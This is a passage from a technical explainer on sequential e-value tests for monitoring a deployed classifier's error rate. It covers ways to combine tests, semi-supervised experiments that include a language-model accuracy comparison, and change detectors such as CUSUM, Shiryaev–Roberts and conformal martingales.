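How much data does it take to make d small? Suppose each step uses n labelled and N unlabelled cases, and the team also collects m1 labelled and m2 unlabelled cases from the null distribution at every step and pools them with the earlier ones. For yes-or-no data, the authors prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

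d ≤ 2√t × [n × √(A / (2 × m1)) + N × √(B / (2 × m2))],

with A = 4 ln 2 + ln(2t/δ) and B = 2 ln 2 + ln(2t/δ).

Their larger simulations ran for 500 steps with n = 15 and N = 135. With these values, δ = 5%, and each of the two terms contributing half the total, the bound requires the following numbers of null cases.

| Bound on d | Labelled null cases per step | Unlabelled null cases per step |
|---|---|---|
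| 1 (no guarantee) | 11 million | 820 million |
| 0.05 | 4.6 billion | 330 billion |

Even in the second row, the false alarm rate could be as high as 10%, the original 5% plus 5 percentage points. No hospital has billions of labelled scans.

The bound is very loose because it adds up a worst-case error for every case at every step, so the true distance may be far smaller. But the bound grows roughly with the square root of t even as the team keeps collecting null data, so it cannot cover a monitor with no planned end. For normally distributed data, *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* cites a bound on the distance that grows with the square root of the number of tested cases divided by the number of null cases. If the null sample stays the same size while the stream continues, this bound also eventually becomes too large to guarantee anything.

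Experimental results are more favourable. In their main application, Tenzer and colleagues tested whether a new language model was more accurate on mathematics questions than an existing one, whose past answers supplied the null data. To measure false alarms, they used the same model in both roles, and they also ran the census experiment with both datasets from the same year. Every test rejected in fewer than 5% of these runs. The existing model had about 176,000 usable answers in one setting and 42,000 in another, far too few for the theoretical bound to be informative. The measured false-alarm rates are therefore the main evidence that an estimated null distribution is good enough, at least for runs of several hundred steps.

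These checks do not cover cases where the label shift assumption fails, because they use the same model twice and so nothing changes. In one of the mathematics experiments, X recorded whether an answer agreed with the answer of a third language model, the judge. Label shift then requires the judge to be equally reliable for both models. But the judge was a Qwen model, the new model was built on a smaller Qwen model, and the existing one was built on Llama. If the two Qwen models tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will agree with the new model's wrong answers more often, and the new model will look more accurate than it is.

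## Combining several tests into one

The hospital can test its classifier with a likelihood-ratio test on the forty weekly labels, a prediction-powered test, a test on the warning flags, or the imputed e-statistic. Which is fastest depends on how far the error rate has risen and how good the flags and predictions are, which the team doesn't know in advance. It can therefore run several tests and merge their evidence into one number with a single alarm threshold.

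### Averages, products and maxima

A weighted average of e-values is itself an e-value if the weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and are fixed in advance. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so their weighted average does too. This holds even if the e-values depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values. In betting terms, the team divides its initial stake among the tests and later adds up the money from all of them. The section on likelihood ratios uses such an average over design errors.

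Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that the plain average is essentially the best rule among those that treat all the tests alike and are valid under any dependence between them. Whenever another such rule gives a value above 1, the average is at least as large.

The team may multiply e-values only if they are sequentially valid, meaning that each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. Two tests that use the same labels usually fail this condition. As an extreme case, suppose the team multiplies the result of the running likelihood-ratio test by itself. Each mistake then multiplies the evidence by 2.25 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.892, so the average factor per label is 1.028 at an error rate of 10%. After 100 labels, the expected evidence against an acceptable model is about 15. The product reaches the alarm threshold of 20 when the original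 test reaches √20, or about 4.5, so the false-alarm probability could be as high as 22%.

Raising the alarm as soon as any test reaches 20 amounts to using the maximum of the e-values, which is not valid either. Suppose each of two tests yields 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, and they never both yield 20. Their maximum reaches 20 with probability 10%, and its expected value is 2. With k tests, dividing the maximum by k restores validity, but the average is never smaller than the result, so the team has no reason to use the corrected maximum. The corresponding rule for p-values is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k. Vovk and Wang show that this rule, unlike the corrected maximum, has no valid alternative that is at least as good in every case and better in some.

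If the tests use separate data, the team can average or multiply their evidence. Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier on different patients, and each runs the likelihood-ratio test. The null hypothesis is that the chance of a mistake on the next label, given all earlier labels from both hospitals, is at most 10%. The team can also average three processes, namely each hospital's evidence and the product of the two. The table gives the approximate number of labels per hospital before an alarm.

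| Combined evidence | Both hospitals at 15% | One at 15%, the other at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 122 | 2,240 |
| Average | 245 | 301 |
| Average of both results and their product | 157 | 333 |

The product is fastest when the classifier has declined at both hospitals. When it has declined at only one, the losing bets at the other cancel most of the evidence. Including the product in the average provides much of the extra speed in the first case and slows detection only slightly in the second. Vovk and Wang study a family of such rules, which average the products of all pairs, all triples and so on.

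### What averaging costs

Let M1 to Mk be k e-processes with equal weights. Then

(M1 + M2 + … + Mk) / k ≥ max(M1, M2, …, Mk) / k.

The logarithm of the average is therefore at most ln(k) below that of the best test, even if the other tests contribute nothing. Dividing ln(k) by the best test's growth rate gives the approximate maximum number of extra labels the combined test needs compared with the best test alone. In the running example, at a true error rate of 15%, this maximum is about 57 labels for two tests, 113 for four, and 188 for ten. It does not depend on α.

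A team that finds one test more promising can give it more weight. If it puts 70% of the stake on one of two tests, the combined test needs about 29 more labels than the better test alone would if the favored test is the better one, and about 98 more if the other is.

A more familiar way to run k tests is to allow each a false-alarm probability of α/k. Each test must then reach k/α, which is 40 for two tests at α = 5%. When one reaches 40, the average is at least 20, so averaging never raises the alarm later than splitting α equally and can raise it earlier. For example, tests at 25 and 15 average 20, though neither has reached 40.

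These comparisons assume that every process is valid for the information the team uses to decide when to stop. Suppose the hospital sees each scan's warning flag before the label arrives. With the flag rates from the previous section and an error rate of 10%, the classifier is wrong on 17.1% of flagged scans, so the running ticket's expected payout on a flagged scan is about 1.04. If the team bets when the next scan is flagged and stops when it isn't, its expected wealth after one round is 1.015, even though the model is acceptable. The likelihood-ratio test is an e-process when the team uses only the labels to decide when to stop, but not when it can also use the next scan's flag.

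The simplest solution is to decide whether to stop only after processing a scan's flag and label together, before looking at the next scan. If that is impossible, *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* recommends applying an adjuster, of the kind described in the section on late labels, to the process built on less information before averaging it with the others. A running p-value needs no adjustment because its guarantee limits the probability that it ever falls below α, and extra information about when to stop cannot change that probability.

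### Mixing whole processes or single steps

In a process average, each test reinvests only its own winnings. The team can instead pool the wealth and divide it again at every step, so that it averages the e-values for that step and multiplies the averages over time. For two tests with weights a and 1 − a, the two methods are:

- process average: a × M1(t) + (1 − a) × M2(t)
- stepwise mixture: the product, over all steps so far, of a × e1 + (1 − a) × e2

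Here e1 and e2 are the two tests' sequential e-values for a step. Both methods keep the 5% guarantee, but they can behave very differently.

The process average and the stepwise mixture are easiest to compare when each gives equal weight to the running likelihood-ratio test and the constant 1, which represents money the team doesn't bet. In the process average, the team sets aside half its initial stake and bets the other half according to the test. The alarm sounds when (M + 1)/2 reaches 20, where M is the test's value, so M must reach 39. In the stepwise mixture, the team bets half its current wealth on every label. A mistake multiplies its total wealth by 1.25 and a correct prediction multiplies it by about 0.972, which are the payouts for a design error of 12.5%.

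| True error rate | Labels needed, unmixed | Process average | Stepwise mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | no estimate | no estimate | 1,510 |
| 15% | 245 | 299 | 314 |
| 25% | 51 | 63 | 86 |

At 15% and 25%, the process average is faster because it sets aside half the stake once, at the start, whereas the stepwise mixture holds back half its wealth at every step. At 12%, the unmixed test loses money in the long run, and so does the half of the stake that follows it. The process average reaches 20 by chance in a little under 60% of runs. Otherwise it settles at 0.5, the half that is never bet. Only the stepwise mixture keeps growing, because its smaller bets suit a smaller decline.

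However, stepwise mixing can be the riskier choice for small declines. Suppose the team combines two likelihood-ratio tests, one designed for an error rate of 12% and one for 25%. Averaging their tickets at each label gives the ticket for a design error of 18.5%, which loses money if the true error rate is 12%. The process average still runs the 12% test unchanged, and needs about 1,755 labels at that rate. At 25%, both methods need just under 40 labels.

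Stepwise mixing is particularly useful when the tests gain evidence at different times. Suppose that after a decline, each of two tests either doubles or halves its evidence at each step, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each test alone has a growth rate of zero because its gains and losses cancel. But an equal mixture multiplies the evidence by 2 a quarter of the time, by 0.5 a quarter of the time, and by 1.25 otherwise. Its growth rate is about 0.11 per step, so it reaches 20 after about 27 steps. Splitting the combined evidence equally again at every step shifts some of it from the test that just gained to the one that just lost, which protects part of each gain.

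The process average is itself a stepwise mixture, with weights that shift towards whichever component has earned the most so far. In the half-and-half example, once the test's evidence has reached M, a share M/(M + 1) of the total wealth is bet on the next label. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, prove that for any valid rule for merging sequential e-values, some strategy does at least as well by betting a fraction of its current wealth on each new e-value and setting the rest aside. The fraction may depend on all earlier e-values. To combine evidence over time, it is therefore enough to consider how to set this fraction at each step.

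### Learning the weights from past steps

The team may change the weights of a stepwise mixture at every step, as long as it chooses them before seeing that step's data. Bad weights reduce power but do not affect the false-alarm guarantee.

Exponentiated gradient is one method for learning the weights. After each step, it computes

new weight of test i ∝ old weight × exp(η × ei / mixture),

where "mixture" is the weighted average of that step's e-values, and η is a learning rate that sets how fast the weights change. The team then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose two tests have equal weights and return 1.5 and 0.9, so the mixture is 1.2. With η = 0.1, the weight of the better test rises from 50% to 51.2%. In a process average, its share of the wealth would rise to 62.5%. Exponentiated gradient moves more slowly, but it can settle on a lasting mixture of several tests. A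 process average usually ends up with almost all its weight on one.

The universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover proposed for investing in shares, does not require choosing a learning rate. For two tests, it runs a separate stepwise mixture for every possible fixed split of the wealth between them. The team's evidence is a weighted average of the wealth from all these mixtures.

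Its shortfall has a known limit. The regret of a method is the difference between its log-evidence and that of the best fixed split in hindsight. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, use a version of the universal portfolio whose regret after n steps is at most

½ × ln(n + 1) + ln(2).

The bound holds for every possible sequence of e-values, with no assumptions about probability. It also lets the team skip computing the universal portfolio and instead use the evidence from the best fixed split in hindsight, divided by 2√(n + 1) after n steps. Without the division, this evidence is not valid, because the team chooses the split after seeing the results. With it, the evidence is never more than the universal portfolio's, so it is an e-process. After 245 steps, the divisor is about 31.

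That is a large potential loss when labels are scarce. The regret bound after 245 steps is about 3.4, more than the log-evidence of 3.0 needed for an alarm, while averaging two whole processes loses at most 0.7 relative to the better one. However, the universal portfolio's regret is measured against the best fixed split, which is never worse than the better single test and may be much better. The bound is also a worst case. If each step is a week of forty labels, the bound is about 2.7 after a year.

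Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that if a method's regret shrinks to zero as a fraction of n, its evidence eventually grows at the rate of the best fixed split. If that rate is g*, the expected detection time cannot be below ln(1/α)/g*, however the weights are chosen. Methods with low regret approach this limit as α shrinks to zero. These results assume that the pairs of e-values are independent and follow the same distribution at every step, and the result on detection times also needs a mild limit on extreme values. They therefore cover a model that has been equally bad from the start, but not one that deteriorates after a year.

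The same theory shows a weakness of the online Newton step, described in the section on bounded losses. Its common version keeps the bet between −1/2 and 1/2. Waudby-Smith and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no data. When the null hypothesis was a mean of at most 0.3 and the true mean was 0.4, its growth rate came close to the best possible. When the null hypothesis was a mean of at most 0.4 and the true mean was 0.9, the best bet lay outside that range, and the growth rate stayed below the best possible however long the test ran. In the running example, a limit of 1/2 corresponds to a design error of 14.5%. This hardly matters if the true error rate is 15%, but at 25% the test needs at least 55 labels instead of 32.

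The regret bound above does not apply to exponentiated gradient, whose usual guarantee is weaker. Under that guarantee, regret can grow like √n, and no test's e-value may fall too far below the largest one at the same step. But exponentiated gradient is much easier to compute with many tests, because it tracks only one weight per test.

### What the imputed statistic adds to other tests

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* uses a stepwise mixture with weights learned by exponentiated gradient. Tenzer and colleagues ask whether adding their imputed e-statistic to a mixture of established tests makes the mixture more powerful. They do not propose the statistic as a replacement for other tests.

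All their tests look for an increase in the frequency of Y = 1. In their comparison of language models, Y = 1 is a correct answer, so a rejection is evidence that the new model is better. A monitoring team needs to code mistakes as Y = 1 instead. If it coded correct predictions as 1, the alarm would sound when the classifier improved rather than when it got worse.

In the label-shift simulations, the frequency of Y = 1 was 50% under the null hypothesis and 52% in the data. Each simulation had 500 steps, with 15 labelled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones per step, and the researchers ran it 500 times. X was a yes-or-no flag, either weak or strong. The weak flag appeared on 65% of cases with Y = 1 and 35% of the others, and the strong flag on 90% and 20%. The established tests were a likelihood-ratio test on the labels, another on the flags, and a prediction-powered test.

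Growth rates show how much evidence the data offered. A likelihood-ratio test on the labels, with the new error rate specified in advance, would need about 250 steps. The table gives the corresponding number for an ideal test on the unlabelled cases' flags, followed by the simulation results.

| Unlabelled cases per step | Flag | Steps for an ideal flag test | How the single tests compared | Effect of adding the imputed statistic |
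|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | weak | 1,390 | imputed statistic ahead for most of the run | large gain in power |
| 135 | weak | 308 | flag test much stronger than with 30 cases | smaller but still significant gain |
| 30 | strong | 252 | flag test the best established one; imputed statistic level with it after enough steps | some gain |
| 135 | strong | 56 | flag test best, with power soon close to 1 | little left to gain |

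The imputed statistic helped most when the flags were weak and few. In that case, the flags gave the flag test little evidence, and the predictions were too inaccurate for prediction-powered inference to help much. With the weak flag, the prediction-powered test was only slightly better than a test using the labels alone.

The comparison leaves out a strong and simple alternative, which is to multiply the e-values from the label test and the flag test instead of averaging them. A team could do this under the joint null hypothesis because the labelled and unlabelled cases don't overlap. With the weak flag and 135 unlabelled cases, an ideal product would need about 140 steps, compared with 250 for the labels alone and 308 for the flags alone. The simulations therefore show that the imputed statistic improves on an average of existing tests, but not that it improves on their best combination.

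They also used many labels. A 500-step run contains 7,500, which would take the hospital more than three and a half years to collect.

In the main experiments, the prediction-powered test could bet on either an increase or a decrease in Y, which put it at a disadvantage. Tenzer and colleagues therefore repeated the label-shift simulations with a one-sided version that bets only on an increase. This version was more powerful than the original, but including the imputed statistic still made the mixture more powerful. With the weak flag, the imputed statistic alone was still clearly better than the one-sided test.

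#### Concept shift

In the concept-shift simulations, X divided the cases into two equally common groups, and the frequency of Y = 1 rose by two percentage points in each. The starting frequencies were 40% and 70% in the low-correlation setting, and 20% and 85% in the high-correlation setting. Each step had 135 unlabelled cases. A likelihood-ratio test of Y given X replaced the test on X, whose distribution did not change. The imputed statistic was the strongest single test in both settings and added considerable power to the mixture, especially when the correlation was low.

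Tenzer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it is the only test that bets on unlabelled data against the null hypothesis about Y given X. This explanation is incomplete, because the unlabelled cases contain no evidence of a concept shift. A likelihood-ratio test given the new rates would have had the highest possible growth rate using the labels alone. The test's advantage in the simulations must therefore come from using the labels better, for example by learning more quickly what to bet on.

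A mixture cannot make up for a weakness that all its components share. For example, every test performed poorly when one group's rate rose by two points and the other's fell by two. The team could add a separate test for each group, but such small changes would still be hard to detect. In the low-correlation setting, averaging two ideal likelihood-ratio tests, one per group, would take about 590 steps to detect the change, longer than the simulation ran.

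#### Language models and census data

Two experiments compared the accuracy of an existing language model and a new one on mathematics questions. The existing model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the new one was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Both were trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The first experiment treated the comparison as a concept shift, with X recording which of two question collections each question came from. Both models answered about 80% of the questions in one collection correctly, but in the other collection the new model scored 53.5% and the old model 50%. Each step had 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled questions. Although X's correlation with accuracy was only 0.2, the imputed statistic outperformed the best established test, and the mixture that included it outperformed the one that did not.

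In the second experiment, X recorded agreement with the judge model from the previous section. The new model's accuracy was 59.4% against 58%, and its agreement with the judge was 55.7% against 55%. With 10 labelled and 10 unlabelled questions per step, the imputed statistic improved the mixture, but every test had low power over 800 steps, as expected when even an ideal test on the labels would need about 740. With 60 unlabelled questions, the gain from the imputed statistic was smaller but still significant. These gains are evidence of higher accuracy only if label shift holds, which is doubtful with this judge.

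The census experiment tested whether private health insurance became more common in California between 2017 and 2019. Each step had 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people, and X included sex, income, disability and other personal details. A likelihood-ratio test on X would have required a model of how all these details vary together, so the researchers did not use one. The imputed statistic outperformed both the prediction-powered test and the likelihood-ratio test on the labels, and adding it to a combination of those two significantly increased power. This is the most favourable setting for the method, because the unlabelled data are rich but hard to use in other ways.

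### What a combined alarm rejects

A combined test is valid under the joint null hypothesis that all its components' null hypotheses are true. Waudby-Smith and colleagues likewise define the null hypothesis of their two-test mixture as the set of distributions under which both components are e-values. If the combined test raises an alarm, the team has evidence that at least one component's null hypothesis is false but does not yet know which one.

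This makes no difference if all the components test the same claim. The likelihood-ratio test on the labels and the prediction-powered test both test the null hypothesis that the error rate is at most 10%. Their average tests the same hypothesis, so its alarm is evidence that the error rate is above 10%.

If one of the combined tests uses only the inputs, the alarm can sound even when the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose the hospital averages the label test with a test on the warning flags, whose null hypothesis is that at most 38% of scans are flagged. The new scanner from the previous section then raises this share to 39.5%, while the error rate stays at 10%. To set off the combined alarm, the flag test has to reach about 40 by itself, which typically takes about 7,800 unlabelled scans, or about two weeks at 4,000 scans a week. The alarm would correctly reject the joint null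 hypothesis, because the flag rate has risen.

Unless label shift holds, adding a flag test or an imputed e-statistic to a valid test of the error rate removes its 5% guarantee for the error rate, because a combination is only as robust as its least robust component. Under label shift, the flag rate can rise only if the error rate does, so the two null hypotheses are equivalent. Without label shift, giving the flag test a small weight only delays the false alarm, because the flag test's evidence keeps growing.

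A team that wants to use both kinds of test can use Vovk and Wang's algorithm to decide which null hypotheses to reject. The algorithm lowers each e-value to allow for the others. For each null hypothesis, it considers every set of null hypotheses that includes it and whose members could all be true together, averages the e-values in each set, and takes the smallest average. If the team rejects only the null hypotheses whose adjusted e-value reaches 20, the probability of rejecting any true one is at most 5%. When the tests are e-processes that share the same information, Ville's inequality extends this guarantee to continuous monitoring.

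The table shows two examples. The label test and the prediction-powered test share the null hypothesis about the error rate, so the adjusted value for the error rate is the average of their two values or the average of all three tests' values, whichever is smaller. The adjusted value for the flag rate is the flag test's own value or the average of all three, whichever is smaller.

| Label test | Prediction-powered test | Flag test | Average of all three | Adjusted value, error rate | Adjusted value, flag rate |
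|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 54 | 21 | 4.5 | 21 |

The combined evidence is 21 in both cases. In the first, the team can conclude that the error rate is above 10%, but in the second only that flags have become more common. The simplest version of the algorithm treats all three null hypotheses as unrelated, so in the first case it would give the two error-rate tests adjusted values of only 16.5 and 19, and the team would miss a justified alarm.

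To make this check, the team must keep a separate running product for each test, because the total wealth of a stepwise mixture doesn't show which test it came from. A mixture with learned weights can also reach 20 when no adjusted value has, because shifting wealth between tests can increase the total. The team would then know that the joint null hypothesis is false, but not whether the error rate has risen. If the team only needs an alarm for the error rate, it should combine the label test with the prediction-powered test and keep the flag test as a separate warning with its own threshold.

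## Detecting a decline that begins after long good service

Most deployed models work well at first and decline later, if they decline at all. The tests described so far accumulate evidence from the first label, so a period of good service leaves them with a very low test statistic when the decline begins.

In the running example, 1,000 labels at an error rate of exactly 10% lower the log-evidence by about 10.9, or 0.0109 per label. If the error rate then rises to 15%, the log-evidence gains 0.01224 per label and has to climb all the way back before it can reach ln 20:

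(10.896 + 2.996) / 0.01224 ≈ 1,135 labels.

At the start of deployment, 245 labels are enough, so the hospital's wait grows from six weeks to 28.

Each good label before the decline adds about 0.89 labels to the detection delay, and more if the model was more accurate. If the error rate was 5% before the decline, the log-evidence fell by 0.034 per label, and detection after 1,000 good labels takes about 3,030 more labels. Old successes also dilute the running risk, but that dilution is part of what the team chose to measure. Basing bets on a window of recent losses reduces the fall in log-evidence because the bets drop to zero while the model does well. The methods below keep the same bet but change when it starts.

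### A new account at every label

A bettor who doesn't know when the decline will begin can open a new account with 1 unit at every label, so that one account starts when the decline does. After label t, the account opened at label j holds the product of the payouts from j to t, so payouts before j don't affect it.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", follows the richest account. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for continuous inspection. If e(t) is the payout on label t, the recursion is

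C(t) = e(t) × max(C(t−1), 1), with C(0) = 0.

If the current account has shrunk below 1 unit, the bettor drops it and continues with a new one. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, from the 1960s, adds up all the accounts instead:

R(t) = e(t) × (R(t−1) + 1), with R(0) = 0.

Both need only one stored number, however many accounts there are. On the ten labels from the section on likelihood ratios, they give:

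| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Plain test | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.26 |
| CUSUM | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.94 | 1.84 | 4.25 | 4.96 | 5.63 | 6.26 | 10.89 | 17.84 | 17.80 | 17.75 |

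CUSUM ends slightly above the plain test because it ignores the two correct predictions at the beginning. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is much larger, but it sums ten accounts that each began with 1 unit.

Neither statistic is an e-process, so raising an alarm at 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. After a long run without mistakes, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic settles at 17, because (17/18) × (17 + 1) = 17. A single mistake would then raise it to 27 and set off the alarm.

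### From a lifetime probability to an average run length

At an error rate of 10%, every account has an expected value of 1, so the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic has an expected value of t after t labels. Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo built a general theory on this property and named such processes e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative process M that starts at 0 and satisfies, under the null hypothesis,

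E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ. An e-process must make do with the 1 unit it starts with, whereas an e-detector receives 1 new unit per label.

Suppose the model stays acceptable and the alarm sounds at time T, when M first reaches a threshold b. If T is finite, M(T) is at least b, so b ≤ E[M(T)] ≤ E[T]. The average number of labels before a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least b. CUSUM never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so it has the same guarantee, but at the same threshold it never raises the alarm sooner.

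A threshold of 1/α thus guarantees an average of at least 1/α labels before a false alarm, but it does not limit the probability of ever raising one to α. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 labels, or half a week at the hospital. The team needs a much higher threshold, such as 10,000, for an average of nearly five years before a false alarm. Even then, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector will eventually raise a false alarm if the error rate stays at 10%.

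An average run length can also hide a high risk of early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of an alarm that sounds at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh, for an average run length of 4. E-detectors rule this out because their probability of a false alarm within the first t labels is at most t/b, where b is the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, that probability is at most 5% over the first 500 labels.

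Ramdas also shows that a detector can count the samples it collects instead of the time that passes, provided the team decides whether to collect each sample before seeing it. The hospital's guarantee is therefore measured in labels collected, so a week in which the radiologist is away uses up none of the allowance for false alarms.

#### How long detection takes

For a threshold of 10,000, the account opened when the decline begins needs about

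ln(10,000) / 0.01224 ≈ 750 labels

to set off the alarm without help from the others. This is three times as long as the plain test needs for a model that is bad from the start, but it does not depend on how long the model had worked well.

The estimate is cautious for the Shiryaev–Roberts detector. Each label adds so little evidence that accounts opened dozens of labels apart hold similar amounts, and hundreds of them contribute to the sum. Treating the log-evidence as a continuous random walk gives an average delay of about 280 labels after long service at 10%. The same approximation gives about 640 labels for CUSUM, but CUSUM's average run length is then around a million labels instead of 10,000. A team that calibrates CUSUM by simulation could lower its threshold to about 100, which would give an average run length near 10,000 and a delay similar to Shiryaev–Roberts.

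Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the Shiryaev–Roberts detector to any loss between 0 and 1. They run one recursion for each of many bet sizes, using the betting factor for bounded losses, and average the results with fixed weights. They prove that, as the threshold increases, the delay divided by the logarithm of the threshold approaches 1 divided by the best growth rate. No detector with the same guaranteed run length does better in that limit. The figure of 750 comes from this calculation for right-or-wrong labels, and the gap between 750 and 280 shows how far a threshold of 10,000 still is from the limit.

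### Keeping the lifetime guarantee

Some teams can't accept a false alarm every few years, for instance if each alarm takes a model out of clinical use. They can still open an account at every label, but must fund all the accounts from the original 1 unit. If the account opened at label j receives w(j), and all these weights add up to at most 1, the recursion becomes

S(t) = e(t) × (S(t−1) + w(t)), with S(0) = 0.

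The money for later accounts is held in reserve until they open. S plus this reserve is a test supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality an alarm at 20 has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses the same formula for two guarantees. It controls the lifetime false-alarm probability if the weights add up to at most 1, and the average run length if each weight is at most 1.

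A simple choice is w(j) = 1/(j(j+1)). The first account gets a half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the total is exactly 1. The account opened after 1,000 good labels gets only about a millionth of a unit, so its bets must multiply its stake by about 20 million to reach 20. That takes

ln(20 × 1,001 × 1,002) / 0.01224 ≈ 1,374 labels.

In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) suggest weights proportional to 1/(j × (1 + ln j)²), which shrink more slowly. The next table compares the methods for a decline to 15%. The restart figures cover only the account opened when the decline begins.

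| Good labels before the decline | Plain test | Restart, weight 1/(j(j+1)) | Restart, slower weights | Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 302 | 288 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 1,135 | 1,374 | 1,191 | 750 |
| 10,000 | 9,150 | 1,750 | 1,420 | 750 |

With one starting time, the restart helps after 10,000 good labels but not after 1,000. At 1,000, the plain test has lost less to erosion than the restarted account loses by starting with such a small stake. With weights of 1/(j(j+1)), the two break even at about 1,300 good labels.

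The full mixture detects the decline sooner because it also includes the neighbouring accounts. The random-walk approximation gives a delay of roughly 900 labels when the decline follows 1,000 labels of good service, and 1,300 when it follows 10,000. The mixture is therefore moderately faster than the plain test in the first case and about seven times as fast in the second.

The lifetime guarantee against false alarms delays detection by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the time before the decline. Saha and Ramdas prove this for changes in an average, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas for changes in a whole distribution. The plain test is adequate for a team that expects a model to last a few hundred labels, but a team that expects years of service has to choose between a faster detector that will occasionally raise a false alarm and a slower one that will probably never raise one.

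### When there is no fixed limit

All these detectors compare the model's error rate with a tolerated rate of 10%. Sometimes a team has no such limit and wants to know only whether something has changed. Conformal test martingales detect change by betting on ranks.

The team chooses how to score each case, for example by the classifier's loss. For each new case, it computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of cases so far, including the new one, that have a lower score than the new case, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A bet is any non-negative function f on this range whose average is 1, and the team multiplies the evidence by f(p) after each new case.

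A close counterpart of the running ticket uses the model's own record in place of the 10% limit. Each mistake scores 1 and each correct prediction scores 0. If 10% of the record consists of mistakes, a mistake gets a p-value above 0.9 and a correct prediction gets one below 0.9. A bet that pays 1.5 for a p-value above 0.9 and 17/18 for one below it is fair, and these are the same payouts as the running ticket's.

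Erosion affects these tests too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which a conformal martingale that is never restarted has a detection delay of at least about 9% of the time before the change, even though its bet matches the new distribution exactly. They also simulated a shift of 1.2 standard deviations in the mean of a normal distribution. When the shift came at the latest time they tried, restarting with weights that add up to at most 1 shortened the median delay by a factor of about 350.

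A change also becomes harder to detect as new cases accumulate, and restarting can't prevent this. The test ranks each case against a record of all earlier ones. If a change occurs after 1,000 cases, then by case 2,000 half the record comes from after the change, and the new scores start to look normal. The test must therefore find the change before the signal fades, which is easier if a long stable record came first.

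Saha and Ramdas use a method that doesn't rely on ranks. For a change in an unknown error rate, it would compute a Shiryaev–Roberts sum against every possible constant rate and use the smallest sum. With a lifetime guarantee, such a detector always has some chance of never detecting a given change, because the new distribution would also have been acceptable as the original one. This reason doesn't apply to a fixed 10% limit, since a lasting rise to 15% exceeds the limit whatever the original rate was.

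*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes how to use conformal tests to decide whether to retrain a model. In its variable schedule, the team splits its training data into three parts and trains three models, each on two of the parts. For each model, it runs a conformal martingale, first on the part left out and then on the new data, and computes a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic from the martingale. It retrains when two of the three statistics reach a threshold. The paper's example sets the threshold at one million, the target for the average number of cases before a false alarm.

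#### A change is not yet a rise in error

A rank test detects a change in the data, whether or not the error rate is above the limit. If a model has had a 20% error rate since its first day, its record is exchangeable and an alarm would be false, even with a limit of 10%. If the error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the data have changed and an alarm is correct, although both rates are below that limit. A bet on high ranks of the loss at least targets harmful changes. A test whose score depends on the inputs, or whose bets can gain from any unusual pattern of ranks, may also react to harmless changes and improvements.

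*Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library MAPIE, shows how easily the two questions can be confused. It monitors a logistic regression on 1,680 labelled cases, with a threshold of 20. In two of the three streams, the inputs shift after case 1,080. The "jumper" method bets on an excess of small p-values, while the "plug-in" method estimates the whole distribution of past p-values and bets on that.

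| Stream | Jumper, delay | Plug-in, delay |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | no alarm | no alarm |
| Mild shift | 192 cases | 409 cases |
| Strong shift | 66 cases | 173 cases |

The mild shift moves every case of one class by three units along one feature, which could make the classes harder or easier to tell apart. The example does not measure the classifier's accuracy after the shift, so its alarms show only that the data changed. In the stream without a shift, the jumper's evidence eroded to 0.00013.

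### PITMonitor and standard drift detectors

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) combines rank bets with the weighted restarts described above. Its method, PITMonitor, tests for changes in a model's calibration. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the outcome is 12, the PIT is 0.84. PITs from a calibrated model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model produces too many near the ends.

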